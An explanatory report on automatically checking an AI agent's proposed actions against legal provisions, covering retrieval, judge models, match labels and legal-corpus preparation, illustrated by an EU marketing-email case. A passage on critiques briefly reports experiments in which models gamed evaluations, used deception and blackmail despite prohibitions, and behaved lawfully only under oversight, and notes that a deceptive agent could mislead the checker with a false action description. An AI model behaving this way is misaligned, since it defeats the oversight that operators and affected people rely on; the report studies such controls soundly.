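# Matching an AI agent's proposed actions to legal provisions with language processing, and how the matching fails

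## What it means to check an AI agent's action against the law

Checking an AI agent's action against the law means comparing what the agent is about to do with the legal rules that apply to it. If the action would break a rule, the software making the comparison stops it or refers it to a person.

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by acting on a computer as well as by writing text. Nearly all agents today are built around a large language model. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a strict use of the term, for systems that can do everything a human expert can do at a keyboard, and a looser one, for systems that plan for themselves and act directly in a virtual or real environment. The looser sense is the relevant one for a shop or an office.

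Agents act through tools, which are programs that a developer has connected to the model, such as a mail server, a payment system or a customer database. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which contains the tool's name and the values it needs, called arguments. The arguments for an email tool, for example, are a recipient, a subject line and a body. The call has no effect until other software executes it. Before that happens, a checking program can hold the call, which at this stage is called the proposed action.

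A company checks its AI agent's actions against a legal corpus, which is a set of provisions. A provision is the smallest part of a law that someone can apply on its own, such as an article, paragraph or subparagraph. It sets conditions, called elements, that determine whom it binds, what conduct it covers and which exceptions it allows. It usually binds the person or company behind the agent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems do not currently have legal duties, so an "unlawful action" by an agent is shorthand for one that would put its operator in breach.

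### From tool call to decision

The check is a chain of four steps.

1. Software describes the action. It turns the tool call, and whatever the company knows of the background, into an account of who does what to whom, with which data and for what purpose.
2. A search retrieves the few provisions in the corpus that may bear on that account. Many systems search with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar content lie close together, and a similarity score measures how close.
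3. A judge model, which is a language model with the task of deciding how a provision bears on an action, reads the description beside each provision. It labels the pair an exact, partial or conflicting match.
4. The program allows the action, blocks it, or escalates it, which means holding it until a person decides.

A check can end in two kinds of error. The check can miss a conflict and let an unlawful action through, or it can raise a false alarm and flag or block a lawful one. Blocking every action would eliminate missed conflicts, so the rate of either error means little without the other.

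The mistakes behind these outcomes can happen at any step, and later steps rarely correct them. If the description leaves out where a piece of customer data came from, the search will probably miss the provision about reusing data, and the judge model then won't receive it. Small error rates also add up. If the first three steps each handle 95 actions in 100 correctly and their mistakes are independent, all three will be correct for about 86 actions in 100 (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

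Some decisions come before the chain runs. Kolt and colleagues list the main ones for anyone who wants an AI system to comply with the law: whose jurisdiction counts, which areas of law to include, how to interpret them, how much assurance to demand, and how to enforce the result. Jurisdiction can be hard to settle because a shop may have its office in one country, its servers in another and its customer in a third, and Kolt and colleagues count all of these among the possible grounds for jurisdiction. A check that makes no mistakes on its own corpus can therefore still apply the wrong country's law.

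### Why check before the action

Most law is enforced after the event, through lawsuits, fines and prosecutions. The threat of these has some effect on a company that deploys an agent, because the company has money and a reputation to lose. It has less effect on the agent, which is not deterred by prison or embarrassment, and enforcement comes too late when an action can't be undone.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make the fullest argument for prevention in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They propose that in high-stakes roles, above all in government, the law should require developers to build agents that refuse illegal acts even when their principal, the person they work for, orders them. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to the principal and obey the law only when the likely penalty for breaking it outweighs the gain. Government is the hardest case, in their view,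 because immunity doctrines often shield officials and the state from liability. A staff of henchmen would then carry out illegal orders that a human civil servant might refuse.

O'Keefe and colleagues would let an agent run some legal risk rather than require perfect obedience to every law, and they say they are unsure when requiring agents to follow the law is justified outside high-stakes settings. A shop's discount email is plainly not high-stakes, but there are still reasons to check it. The shop answers for what its agent sends, the agent can send a great many messages before anyone looks, and no lawyer can read each one first. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argue that an agent would lose much of its efficiency if it had to consult a human lawyer at every legal question.

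Such a scheme needs software that can reason about law. Earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate a few chosen rules into code by hand. *Law-Following AI* rests on the observation that language models can now work from the legal text itself. Its figures, now old, come from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, applied a given rule to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, while language models recalled the right rule from memory only 59.2% of the time. That gap is a good reason to have a retrieval step, which gives the model the text so that it doesn't have to recall it. Scores have risen since then, and O'Keefe and colleagues, in the workshop proceedings, put GPT-5 almost twenty percentage points above GPT-3.5 on the same tests.

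Knowing the law doesn't guarantee obeying it, though, and the main published critique starts there. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts the legal half of the proposal. Spanish law already has entities that carry duties and can be fined without being legal persons, and British unit trusts are similar. But she doubts that training can make compliance last. In some experiments she cites, models recognised that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour to pass. In others, agents resorted to deception and blackmail, often despite explicit prohibitions. She calls the danger "performative compliance", where an agent behaves lawfully during testing and differently once oversight weakens.

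She also raises a problem that better training would not remove. An agent that optimises for the letter of the law may find the nearest course of action that satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose. To follow the spirit instead, it has to infer what the rule is for, which brings back the disputes about values that relying on law was supposed to avoid.

Her remedies include controls that continue to monitor the agent after deployment, and a check outside the agent is one such control. This answers part of the doubt, because the agent's call has to pass the check whether or not the agent is sincere. However, the judge model is also a trained model with its own failings, and if the agent describes its own action, a deceptive agent can write a misleading description. The gap between letter and spirit also remains, since the check compares actions with wording too.

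Another objection is that automated compliance could be too strict. Participants at the 2025 workshop in Cambridge compared it to perfect enforcement, which people tend to resent even for laws they support. One of their examples was the EU's data protection rules, which regulators enforce selectively. Full automation could apply some provisions more strictly than legislators ever expected.

### Earlier work on matching facts to law

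Judges in civil law countries have to base their decisions on articles of statute, and researchers were trying to predict which articles fit the facts of a case before AI agents existed. One early system used a separate yes-or-no classifier for each article. Later systems used neural networks to encode the facts and the articles as vectors, or embeddings.

Most of these systems predicted a list of articles for the whole case, without showing which fact called for which article. *Learning Fine-grained Fact-Article Correspondence in Legal Cases* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2021) matched articles to individual facts. It used close to 600 Chinese criminal judgments for each of two offences, causing traffic accidents and intentional injury. Fifteen annotators with training in criminal law spent a month marking every article relevant to each fact, which produced 23,306 matching pairs and 362,520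 non-matching pairs. The best system reached an F1 score of 96.3% at recommending articles. (F1 combines the share of recommendations that are right with the share of right articles that the system finds.) Splitting each article into a premise and a conclusion before matching, an early form of working with elements, also helped.

This high score does not carry over to agents. The system chose among 56 articles for one offence and 30 for the other, while checking an agent's action may involve thousands. Its facts came from a judgment, so a court had already established them and written them down in legal prose. An agent's tool call has no such account. The annotators also found that the judgments often left out articles that applied, so treating official citations as the correct answers is risky.

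*A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (Constant, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) moves the matching to before the agent acts. Its example is a self-driving car that must decide whether section 38750(b) of the California Vehicle Code allows it to start. The section allows tests on public roads if, among other things, the driver has the right class of licence, sits ready to take over, and works for or on behalf of the manufacturer. The manufacturer must also have five million dollars of insurance or an equivalent.

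The method has three parts. First, a language model turns the section of law into a decision path, a series of criteria that the system tests one at a time, each with a consequence. This step relies on an earlier experiment by Janatian and colleagues, who had GPT-4 convert 40 articles of legislation. Reviewers rated the automatic path as good as or better than a human's for 60% of the articles, and judged 90% either perfect or in need of slight changes. An expert would still have to verify each path. Second, an expert system, a program that follows explicit if-then rules, applies the path so that a person can trace every decision. Third, a Bayesian network handles uncertain facts by updating the probability of a criterion as evidence comes in.

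They work through the criterion "on public roads". The car starts with a probability of 0.3 that it is on one. Map data then arrive that are four times as likely on a public road as off it (0.8 against 0.2), and Bayes' rule gives

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63.

A sensor reading that only slightly favours a public road (0.55 against 0.45) raises this to about 0.68. The system then picks the more likely answer and treats it as certain in the rest of its reasoning.

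That last step is the weak point because it ignores a chance of almost one in three that the criterion is not met. A cautious check would keep that chance in the calculation or refer the question to a person. The numbers are illustrative, and Constant and colleagues did not test a car. Still, the outline is close to the chain above: break the provision into conditions, test each against the known facts, and decide before acting.

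### A birthday email

Suppose an online shop in the EU uses an agent for its customer mail. The agent proposes to send a past customer a birthday discount. The customer never consented to marketing and never objected to it. The shop has the customer's date of birth because it once had to verify their age.

The two EU laws that matter most are the ePrivacy Directive, whose Article 13 is headed *Unsolicited communications*, and the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). *Data Protection Principles*, from Malta's data protection authority (the IDPC), reproduces the wording of the two GDPR Article 5 principles in the table.

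| Provision | Gist | The birthday email |
|---|---|---|
| ePrivacy Directive, Art. 13(1) | Direct marketing by email needs the recipient's prior consent. | The customer never consented. |
| ePrivacy Directive, Art. 13(2) | Exception: a seller that got the address from a customer during a sale may advertise its own similar products, if the customer has a clear, free and easy chance to object, both on giving the address and in every message. | The customer never objected. Nobody has established whether the shop offered the chance. |
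| GDPR, Art. 5(1)(b) | Collect personal data for specified purposes, and do not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. | The shop collected the date of birth to verify age and would now use it for marketing. |
| GDPR, Art. 5(1)(c) | Use only data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. | A discount does not need a date of birth. A birthday discount does. |
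| GDPR, Art. 6 | Processing needs a legal ground, such as consent, a contract, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. | Without consent, the shop needs another ground for using the date of birth. |
| GDPR, Art. 21 | A person may object to direct marketing at any time, and the processing for it must then stop. | No objection so far. |

The example is harder than it looks. A checker that applied only Article 13(1) would block the email. After a quick reading of Article 13(2), it might allow the email because the recipient is a past customer who never objected. But Article 13(2) depends on whether the customer had the opportunity to object, and the lack of an objection doesn't prove that they did. If the checkout page offered no way to refuse, the exception doesn't apply.

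The date of birth is a separate problem and easier to miss. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR mentions neither email nor marketing, so a search for rules on marketing emails may miss it. The tool call includes the address and the message text but doesn't show why the shop holds the date. The two laws also take effect differently. The GDPR applies directly, while a directive works through the statutes each member state passes to implement it, so the email provision that binds this shop is in national law.

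Both laws are under revision. The European Commission published its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, in November 2025. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations between the institutions could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). On 17 November, *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) still described the changes to the GDPR as planned, so the provisions in the table were still in force at that point.

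The drafts would leave most of the example unchanged. The law firm Kennedys writes in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the Commission's ePrivacy changes concern security, breach notices and access to data on users' devices. Another firm, Osborne Clarke, published a marked-up copy of the directive, *Directive on privacy and electronic communications and the digital Omnibus* (2025), which shows no additions to Article 13. For the GDPR, the Council of the EU's compromise text of May 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, rewrites Article 5(1)(b) only for archiving, research and statistics, and does not amend Articles 5(1)(c), 6 or 21.

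One recital in the May text comes close to covering the shop's mailing agent. It would let companies treat the processing of personal data in developing and deploying AI systems as a legitimate interest "where appropriate", except where other laws explicitly require consent. Article 13(1) requires consent for marketing email, so the exception would apply to the shop.

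## What exact, partial and conflicting matches are

The labels exact, partial and conflicting describe how one provision bears on one proposed action. They depend on the provision's elements, so a checker has to separate those elements before it can assign a label.

### The elements of a provision

The consent rule for marketing email in Article 13(1) of the ePrivacy Directive has five parts:

- People: any sender, and a recipient who is a natural person (a human being, as opposed to a company).
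- Conduct: using email for direct marketing.
- Condition: the recipient has not given prior consent.
- Exception: the seller got the address during a sale and meets the other terms of Article 13(2).
- Command: the provision forbids the conduct.

Software that reads only paragraph 1 of *Article 13 Unsolicited communications* will miss the exception in paragraph 2 and the limit to natural persons in paragraph 5.

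The part of a provision that matters most later on is its command, which can forbid, require or permit something. *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract the command from each article, along with the conditions for applying the article and the pattern of facts it describes. The method leaves out penalties because nobody can know the consequence before deciding whether the article fits.

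Other lists of elements suit other areas of law. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) deals with criminal cases and includes mental state, harm and causation. *GoldCoin* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) deals with privacy law and lists the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, their roles, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves, such as purpose or consent. This second list is closer to what a mailing agent needs, because consent and purpose often decide whether a shop's newsletter is lawful, while the shop's state of mind rarely does.

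Each element can be met, not met or open. An element is open if a fact is missing, or if the facts are known but people could reasonably disagree about whether they satisfy the wording. Most elements are cumulative, so the provision does not cover the action if any one of them is not met, even if others are open. Some elements are alternatives. For example, Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal grounds for using personal data and requires only one, so the shop is in breach only if all six fail. If an exception is met, the provision does not cover the action.

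### Working definitions

Nobody seems to have published a definition of exact, partial and conflicting matches between an AI agent's action and a legal provision. These are working definitions:

- Exact match: the known facts settle every element, so the provision applies to the action.
- Partial match: some elements are met, none has failed, and at least one is unknown or disputed.
- Conflicting match: the provision applies and the action breaks what it requires or forbids.

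Every conflicting match also meets the definition of an exact match, because an action can only break a provision that applies to it. The simplest fix is to use "conflicting" whenever it fits and keep "exact" for provisions that apply and that the action complies with.

Three labels are also too few. Most provisions in a legal corpus are irrelevant to a given email and need a fourth label, "does not apply", which means that a necessary element fails or an exception is met. A fifth label, "cannot be determined", is for pairs that the checker cannot assess, for example because the description of the action contradicts itself or the provision refers to a national statute that the corpus lacks. A partial match, by contrast, should come with a list of the open elements so that somebody can settle them.

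The nearest published scheme comes from OptiGov, a research project in Lisbon. Its system, ARCCS, compares documents such as terms of use with requirements that it extracts from a law. If ARCCS decides that a requirement applies, it labels the document "compliant", "non-compliant", "insufficient information" or "human required". It uses the last label for ambiguous or contradictory material, and whenever the model's confidence is below 70%. These labels cover roughly the same cases as the five above, but they describe documents, which are much longer than tool calls and do not carry out actions.

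### Fit and lawfulness

Fit is how far the facts meet the provision's elements. Lawfulness also depends on the provision's command, such as a prohibition or a permission, so the main mistake in using the three-way scheme is to judge lawfulness from fit alone. For example, sending an email that exactly fits a prohibition is a violation, but if the email exactly fits a permission, that permission allows it.

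Fan and colleagues show this in two lines of logic. They write n⁺ for a provision that permits a flow of information and n⁻ for one that forbids it:

permitted by n⁺ ⇔ (P, R) ∧ T ∧ Ω

forbidden by n⁻ ⇔ (P, R) ∧ T ∧ Ω

P stands for the parties, R for their roles, T for the type of information and Ω for the terms of the transfer. The right-hand sides are identical, so the same facts, matched equally well, lead to opposite results depending only on the type of provision.

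The mix of permitting and forbidding provisions in a law therefore matters. Fan and colleagues worked with 309 provisions of the HIPAA Privacy Rule, the US rule on health information, of which 269 permit a transfer and 40 forbid one. A checker that treated every exact match as a violation would be wrong for 87% of these provisions. Treating every exact match as a clearance would be wrong for only 13%, but each of those errors would miss a conflict.

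They leave out provisions that require something, but a compliance check has to include them. Checking a requirement takes two comparisons, one to see whether the duty arises and one to see whether the action fulfills it. The full table therefore has three columns.

| Fit | The provision forbids | The provision requires | The provision permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every element is met | Violation: conflicting | Exact if the action does what the provision requires, otherwise conflicting | Clearance under this provision: exact |
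| Some are met, at least one is open | Possible violation: partial | Possible duty: partial | Possible clearance: partial |
| A necessary element fails | No violation of this provision: does not apply | No duty: does not apply | No clearance, so any general ban still stands: does not apply |

Under these definitions, a prohibition can never be labelled "exact", which removes the worst confusion. "Partial" is still ambiguous because it means that the action may be unlawful when the provision is a prohibition, but that a defence may be missing when the provision is a permission. The record of each check should therefore include the provision's command, such as prohibition or permission, as well as the label.

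Clearing an action under one provision also doesn't clear it under the others. Article 13(4) of the ePrivacy Directive bans marketing emails that conceal the sender's identity or lack a valid address for opting out. It begins "In any event", so it binds even a sender who has consent or meets every term of Article 13(2). The program has to combine all the labels before it decides whether to allow, block or escalate the whole action.

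Relevance is also different from fit and lawfulness. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a language model a list of tool calls already classed as violations and has it pick the "most relevant provisions" for each. That is a sensible way to document known violations. But when an action is only proposed and its status is not yet known, a list of relevant provisions doesn't establish whether the action fits any of them or whether it is lawful.

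### Two meanings of "conflict"

A conflicting match is a conflict between an action and a provision. Lawyers also speak of a conflict when two provisions lead to different results on the same facts. Articles 13(1) and 13(2) conflict in this way, but the drafters resolved it by opening paragraph 2 with "Notwithstanding paragraph 1". Where drafters haven't resolved a conflict, lawyers use general rules, such as preferring the more specific provision to the broader one.

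A checker that used one label for both kinds of conflict would raise false alarms about emails that an exception allows. The person reviewing an alarm also couldn't tell whether to change the email or find out which provision prevails.

One legal provision can make another inapplicable, as in *Inteligo Media*, a recent judgment summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest November 2025* (2025). A Romanian publisher of legal news emailed a daily newsletter to readers who opened a free account, with summaries of new legislation and links to its articles. The Romanian data protection authority fined the publisher because the publisher could not prove that a number of users had expressly consented.

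The Court held that the newsletter, although informative, was direct marketing because it was meant to draw readers to a paid subscription. It also held that opening a free account can count as the "sale" of a service, since the price of the paid subscription covers the cost of the free account. A judge model using the everyday meaning of "sale" would probably have marked that element as not met.

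The Court then held that when a company uses an email address in accordance with Article 13(2) of the ePrivacy Directive, the conditions in Article 6(1) of the GDPR "are not applicable". This is because Article 95 of the GDPR avoids adding obligations where the Directive already sets specific ones with the same objective. So the right label for one provision can depend on the label of another, in a different law. A checker that labels each pair separately will get such cases wrong unless it then checks the labels against each other.

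### What happens when labels are merged

Most published label sets have fewer than five labels, so some labels have to cover several situations. An early set comes from *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), which pairs 607 non-disclosure agreements with 17 fixed statements, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." For each pair, a model must decide whether the contract entails the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it, and point to the passages that prove the answer.

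The scheme applies to an agent's actions if each one is written as a statement, such as "The shop may send this email". Entailment then means that the provision allows the action, and contradiction means that it conflicts with the action. The scheme has no label for a partial match, so "Not mentioned" has to cover everything else, including provisions that don't apply and provisions that might apply, depending on a fact no one has looked up.

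The models were also much worse at finding contradictions than entailments. A large version of BERT, a language model from 2018, reached an F1 score of 0.83 for entailment and 0.36 for contradiction. Koreeda and Manning attribute this to the small number of contradictions in the data. The models are long out of date, but contradictions are likely to be scarce too in a shop where most of the agent's actions are lawful.

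Exceptions caused particular trouble. A contract may forbid disclosure to "any person or entity" and then add "except its employees", which turns the ban into a permission for employees. When the exception was in the same passage, accuracy on the rarer answer fell from 77% to 40%. When it was elsewhere in the contract, accuracy fell from 72% to zero, although there were few such cases. Articles 13(1) and 13(2) have the same structure.

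*LegalBench* (2023) reuses these contracts with only two labels, supported and unsupported. The unsupported examples include both passages that contradict the statement and random passages about something else. Combining the two does little harm in a reading test, but in a compliance check it would put a provision that forbids the email in the same class as one about product labelling.

Chi and colleagues use a classifier, a smaller model trained on past cases, to propose three articles. GPT-4o then works in two stages. It first compares the facts with each article's elements and must answer "match" or "not match", then picks the most applicable of the matching articles. When someone breaks into a building and wrecks it, the facts may match the articles on both intrusion and property damage, but if the damage is the main issue, only the property damage article is the right prediction.

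The best versions predicted the right articles for 87.6% of Chinese criminal cases and 83.2% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Chi and colleagues then removed each stage in turn. Removing the comparison of elements lowered accuracy by about one point, to 86.2% and 82.3%, while removing the final choice lowered it to 59.5% and 28.7%.

These results suggest that choosing among articles matters far more than matching them when the aim is to predict which ones a court will cite. In a compliance check, however, the email must satisfy every provision that applies to it, including the minor ones, so keeping only the most applicable article would discard conflicts. Forcing a choice between "match" and "not match" has a similar effect, because a judge model that treats an open element as a failure will miss a possible violation.

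Tests can easily leave out cases where a law does not apply. *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025), a collection of privacy and AI cases, has the labels permitted, prohibited and not applicable. But Li, Chen and colleagues report in *ContextLens* (2026) that its GDPR test set contains 150 permitted cases, 478 prohibited ones and none where the GDPR does not apply. A model could get a perfect score on that set without identifying a single case where the GDPR is irrelevant. Li and colleagues also warn that when a search returns irrelevant rules, models may invent facts to make those rules fit.

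Li and colleagues did the most to treat missing facts separately. In their method, a model checks a law's provisions one by one and answers "not sure" where the case description leaves the point open. Between 98% and 100% of the test cases had at least one such gap, with an average of about five to seven per case. Gaps were more common in wrong judgments than in right ones. When GPT-4o mini applied Article 6 of the GDPR, there were gaps in 69% of its wrong judgments and 40% of its right ones.

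Even so, the method drops the gaps at the end, when fixed rules combine the answers into a single verdict. In one case, Microsoft had updated its privacy policy and told its users. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" for consent, "not sure" for contract and "no" for legal obligation. Because no ground was confirmed, the rules returned "prohibited", while the benchmark's answer was "permitted". Li and colleagues think "prohibited" may be defensible. But Article 6 requires only one of the grounds it lists, and contract was still unresolved, so the match should have been labelled partial.

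The opposite merger, treating an open element as harmless, leads to missed conflicts. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who accepts ChatGPT's terms of use. Most models would call that consent valid, but consent from a child under 13 in the EU is not valid without a guardian's authorisation.

A system that keeps the labels apart can leave many requirements undecided. OptiGov's system compared the terms of use of WhatsApp, ChatGPT and Netflix with 100 requirements from the GDPR, and answered "insufficient information" for 89, 94 and 99 of them. Many GDPR duties depend on internal records that a company doesn't publish. In a second test, the system received 100 synthetic public procurement records with dates and amounts, and 2.3% to 8.8% of its answers were "insufficient information", depending on the model. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different laws. But a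 bare tool call is more like the terms of use than the procurement records, so a checker that receives only the call will leave most questions unanswered.

### Labels for the birthday email

| Provision | Command | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ePrivacy Directive, Art. 13(1) | Forbids | Partial | The message is marketing email to a private person who never consented. The exception in Art. 13(2) is open. |
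| ePrivacy Directive, Art. 13(2) | Permits | Partial | The recipient is a past customer. Nobody knows whether the shop offered a chance to object when it took the address. |
| GDPR, Art. 5(1)(b) | Forbids | Partial | Whether marketing is incompatible with the original age check is disputed. |
| GDPR, Art. 5(1)(c) | Requires | Partial | Whether the date is necessary depends on how the shop defines the purpose. |
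| GDPR, Art. 6 | Requires | Partial | There is no consent. Legitimate interest is open as a ground for using the date of birth. |
| GDPR, Art. 21 | Requires | Does not apply | The duty to stop arises when a customer objects, and this one hasn't. |

The labels for Article 13 depend on whether the checkout page offered a way to refuse marketing, which the shop can look up. If it did not, Article 13(2) does not apply, Article 13(1) becomes a conflicting match, and the program should block the email. If it did, and the email also offers a way to refuse and advertises products similar to the earlier purchase, Article 13(2) becomes an exact match and the ban in Article 13(1) no longer applies. Under *Inteligo Media*, the shop then also needs no ground under Article 6 to use the email address. The Court's conclusion was about the address, so it is safer to assume that the shop still needs a ground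 to use the date of birth.

No record can show whether the shop complies with Article 5(1)(b), because that depends on how the word "incompatible" is interpreted, which a lawyer would have to decide. The Romanian authority thought that Inteligo Media had broken this kind of rule by using account data for a newsletter, which suggests that the shop's position is weak. The shop could avoid the question by sending the discount on a date unrelated to the customer's birthday.

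Article 21 would be a conflicting match if the customer had objected. The GDPR's *Chapter III Rights of the data subject* gives a general right to object in Article 21(1), which a company can sometimes override by showing compelling legitimate grounds. That exception does not apply to objections to direct marketing under Article 21(2). A judge model that received only Article 21(1) might look for compelling grounds and label the pair a partial match, even though the email was plainly unlawful.

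## Preparing the legal text

Before a checker can label anything, someone has to turn statutes into a legal corpus. This means choosing which laws to include, splitting them into provisions, and storing each provision with the facts a judge model will need. Every later check uses the same corpus, so one mistake in it can produce the same wrong label thousands of times.

### Choosing the laws

A search can return only what the corpus contains. If the shop loads only the GDPR, a search on the birthday email finds Articles 5, 6 and 21, and the judge model labels them. The record looks complete, but it omits the ban on marketing email without consent, which comes from the ePrivacy Directive.

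Loading the directive only partly solves this, because the national statute that implements it may have an unexpected name. Germany put its version of Article 13 in section 7 of its Act against Unfair Competition, which someone collecting "privacy laws" could easily overlook. A collection can also include the national rule but lack the relevant EU law. *Bundesrecht* (Darji, Heckelmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a corpus of 6,873 German federal laws and regulations, far more than the 150 hand-picked provisions in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. Because it covers only federal law, it would give the shop the German email rule but not the GDPR.

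Some of what a checker needs is not in statutes. The broad meaning of "sale" in *Inteligo Media*, for example, comes from a judgment. Statutes can also omit amounts. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) left four questions out of a test on French tax law because each answer was a figure that officials adjust every year and publish outside the tax code.

One easy safeguard is to list every law that the corpus cites but does not contain. Article 95 of the GDPR cites the ePrivacy Directive, so this list would have shown that the directive was missing from the shop's corpus. The list will miss any law that no loaded provision cites, so a lawyer should still approve the selection of laws, and the record of each check should include the laws that the program searched.

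### Splitting the text

The simplest way to split a statute is to cut it every few hundred words, regardless of where sections begin and end. *NitiBench* (2025), a study of question answering on Thai law, found that about 20% of sections did not fit into a single piece under any simple method of this kind. A search then has to find several pieces to recover one whole rule, and any piece it misses may contain an exception.

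Search works better when legal text is split along the law's own divisions. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) compared 21 search methods on 525 questions. The top ten results contained an average of 47% of the correct sections when the text was split into subsections and 46% when it was split into whole sections. Splitting into sentences came next, and the difference from whole sections was not statistically significant. Fixed-length windows and groupings by topic did significantly worse. Good splitting is not enough on its own, because even the best method's top ten results missed more than half of the correct sections on average.

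*Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph* (2026) found that sentences and numbered items scored highest in tests on German law, and that whole sections did worse than arbitrary pieces of 100 words. It measures efficiency, so a long section counts against a method even when it contains the right sentence. This result is therefore compatible with the earlier one it seems to contradict, since whole sections can be about as easy to find as smaller units and still bring a lot of irrelevant text with them.

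Small units suit a compliance check because each label then belongs to one rule. But a small unit can lose the text that limits it. For example, Article 13(1) of the ePrivacy Directive reads as an absolute ban on marketing email without consent when it is separated from Article 13(2).

A partial remedy is to copy the parent text into each unit. *Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (de Martim, 2025) gives an example from Article 5 of the Brazilian constitution, where an opening sentence introduces a list of rights. The first item states that men and women are equal in rights and obligations, and its stored unit begins with the opening sentence in square brackets. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR needs the same treatment because it starts mid-sentence, and the subject, "personal data", is in the line above.

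Article 13(2) creates an exception to Article 13(1) and refers back to it with the opening words "Notwithstanding paragraph 1". Article 13(1) never mentions the exception, so following its references doesn't lead to Article 13(2). Including the parent text of Article 13(1) doesn't help either, because Article 13(2) is its neighbour, not its parent. The corpus should therefore store every reference in both directions and mark the ones that create exceptions.

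### What to store with each provision

STARA, a research tool for surveying statutes, splits legal codes into small provisions and attaches to each one its place in the hierarchy, its defined terms and its cross-references. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, describe it as a way to keep a system current, since updating the stored text is enough and nobody has to retrain the model. A compliance check needs a few more fields. For Article 13(1), they might look like this:

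| Field | Entry for Article 13(1) | Error if it is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Anyone who sends marketing email | The program skips a rule that binds the shop. |
| Territory | The member state whose statute contains the rule | The program applies another country's version. |
| Dates in force | First and last day of the national wording | The program applies repealed or future law. |
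| Definitions | "Electronic mail", "consent" | The judge model falls back on everyday meanings. |
| Exceptions | Article 13(2) | The rule reads as an absolute ban. |
| Cross-references | Article 13(5), which limits the rule to natural persons | The program flags lawful email to companies. |

A definition can make a rule broader than its wording suggests. The directive defines electronic mail as any text, voice, sound or image message that the network or the recipient's device can store until the recipient collects it. That includes a text message to a phone, which a judge model without the definition might treat as outside the rule.

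The ePrivacy Directive takes its definition of "consent" from the Data Protection Directive of 1995, which the GDPR has since repealed. Under Article 94 of the GDPR, references to the old directive count as references to the GDPR. Software that follows the citation literally will therefore reach a repealed law, and it needs to apply Article 94 to find the current definition.

### Resolving cross-references

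About a quarter of the text fields in the German corpus (154,584 of 592,438) contain at least one reference, which is enough to need automatic handling. Darji and colleagues process references in three steps. A parser breaks each citation into its parts. A normaliser expands shorthand, so that a citation of "section 2, paragraph 1, number 1, number 7, paragraph 2" of the Copyright Act becomes three separate targets. Finally, a resolver looks up each target and returns its text. If the resolver can't find the exact sentence or item, it returns the provision that contains it and records the level it reached.

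On 2,944 German citations, the parser and normaliser achieved F1 scores of at least 98.4% for articles, paragraphs, sentences and numbers, but only 83.6% for lettered items, though the test had just 29 of those. Darji and colleagues then checked 433 resolved targets by hand and found 94.5% correct. Every section and paragraph was correct, but only 83.3% of sentences were, mostly because lists inside a provision caused sentences to be miscounted. These errors matter because exceptions often occupy a single sentence.

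These figures somewhat overstate how well the software works. It starts from a citation that someone has already located in the text, and the hand check left out citations to provisions that lawmakers had since repealed or renumbered.

The system uses fixed rules and takes about 33 microseconds per citation. Language models are slower, and there is less evidence for them. *An Senegalese Legal Texts Structuration Using LLM-augmented Knowledge Graph* (2025) had several models extract "refers to" links from Senegalese law, and in one example only the larger ones, such as GPT-4, expanded a range of articles correctly. Those models are now old, but fixed rules still seem the better choice for standard-form citations. A language model could handle the vague ones, such as "applicable data protection law".

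Resolving a reference identifies the provision it points to, but a search may still miss the provision that contains the reference because its own text includes so little detail. In a Danish example from *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026), section 201 of a law on children provides that the state pays for the consulting function "according to section 163". Only section 163 explains that this means free advice for disabled children and their families. Someone who asks who pays for the advice needs section 201, but its wording barely resembles the question.

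In one study, a language model wrote questions that required following a reference in the law. Questions that ordinary keyword or embedding search could already answer were discarded, which left 158 in Danish and 300 in Polish. Another model then read each law and added a short explanation to every provision before the search. With these explanations, the better search method placed the right provision in its top ten results for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones.

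That is a real gain, since the set included only questions on which ordinary search had failed, but over 40% remain unsolved. Jalocha and Michelsen examined four Polish failures and found that the added explanation mostly repeated the provision or otherwise added nothing new. Copying in the text of the cited provision would avoid that failure but make the units longer.

Another option is to follow references after the search. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles* (2026) does this for the 725 articles of the Japanese Civil Code. Whenever one of the ten retrieved articles cites another, the system adds the cited article, which typically brings the total to between 11 and 17. This takes little extra work, but it follows references only from the citing article to the cited one, so it would not lead from Article 13(1) to its exception.

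### Extracting duties and finding whom they bind

Many provisions in a statute set up authorities, define terms or give powers to officials rather than impose duties on companies. Extracting the duties and recording whom each one binds keeps the other provisions out of the check on the agent's actions.

*From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) describes earlier attempts to identify duties in legal text. Analysts first annotated them by hand. Later tools searched for typical sentence patterns but often missed duties inside conditions and exceptions. A tool that analysed the grammar of the GDPR still had trouble with complex sentences and with identifying what pronouns and similar expressions referred to.

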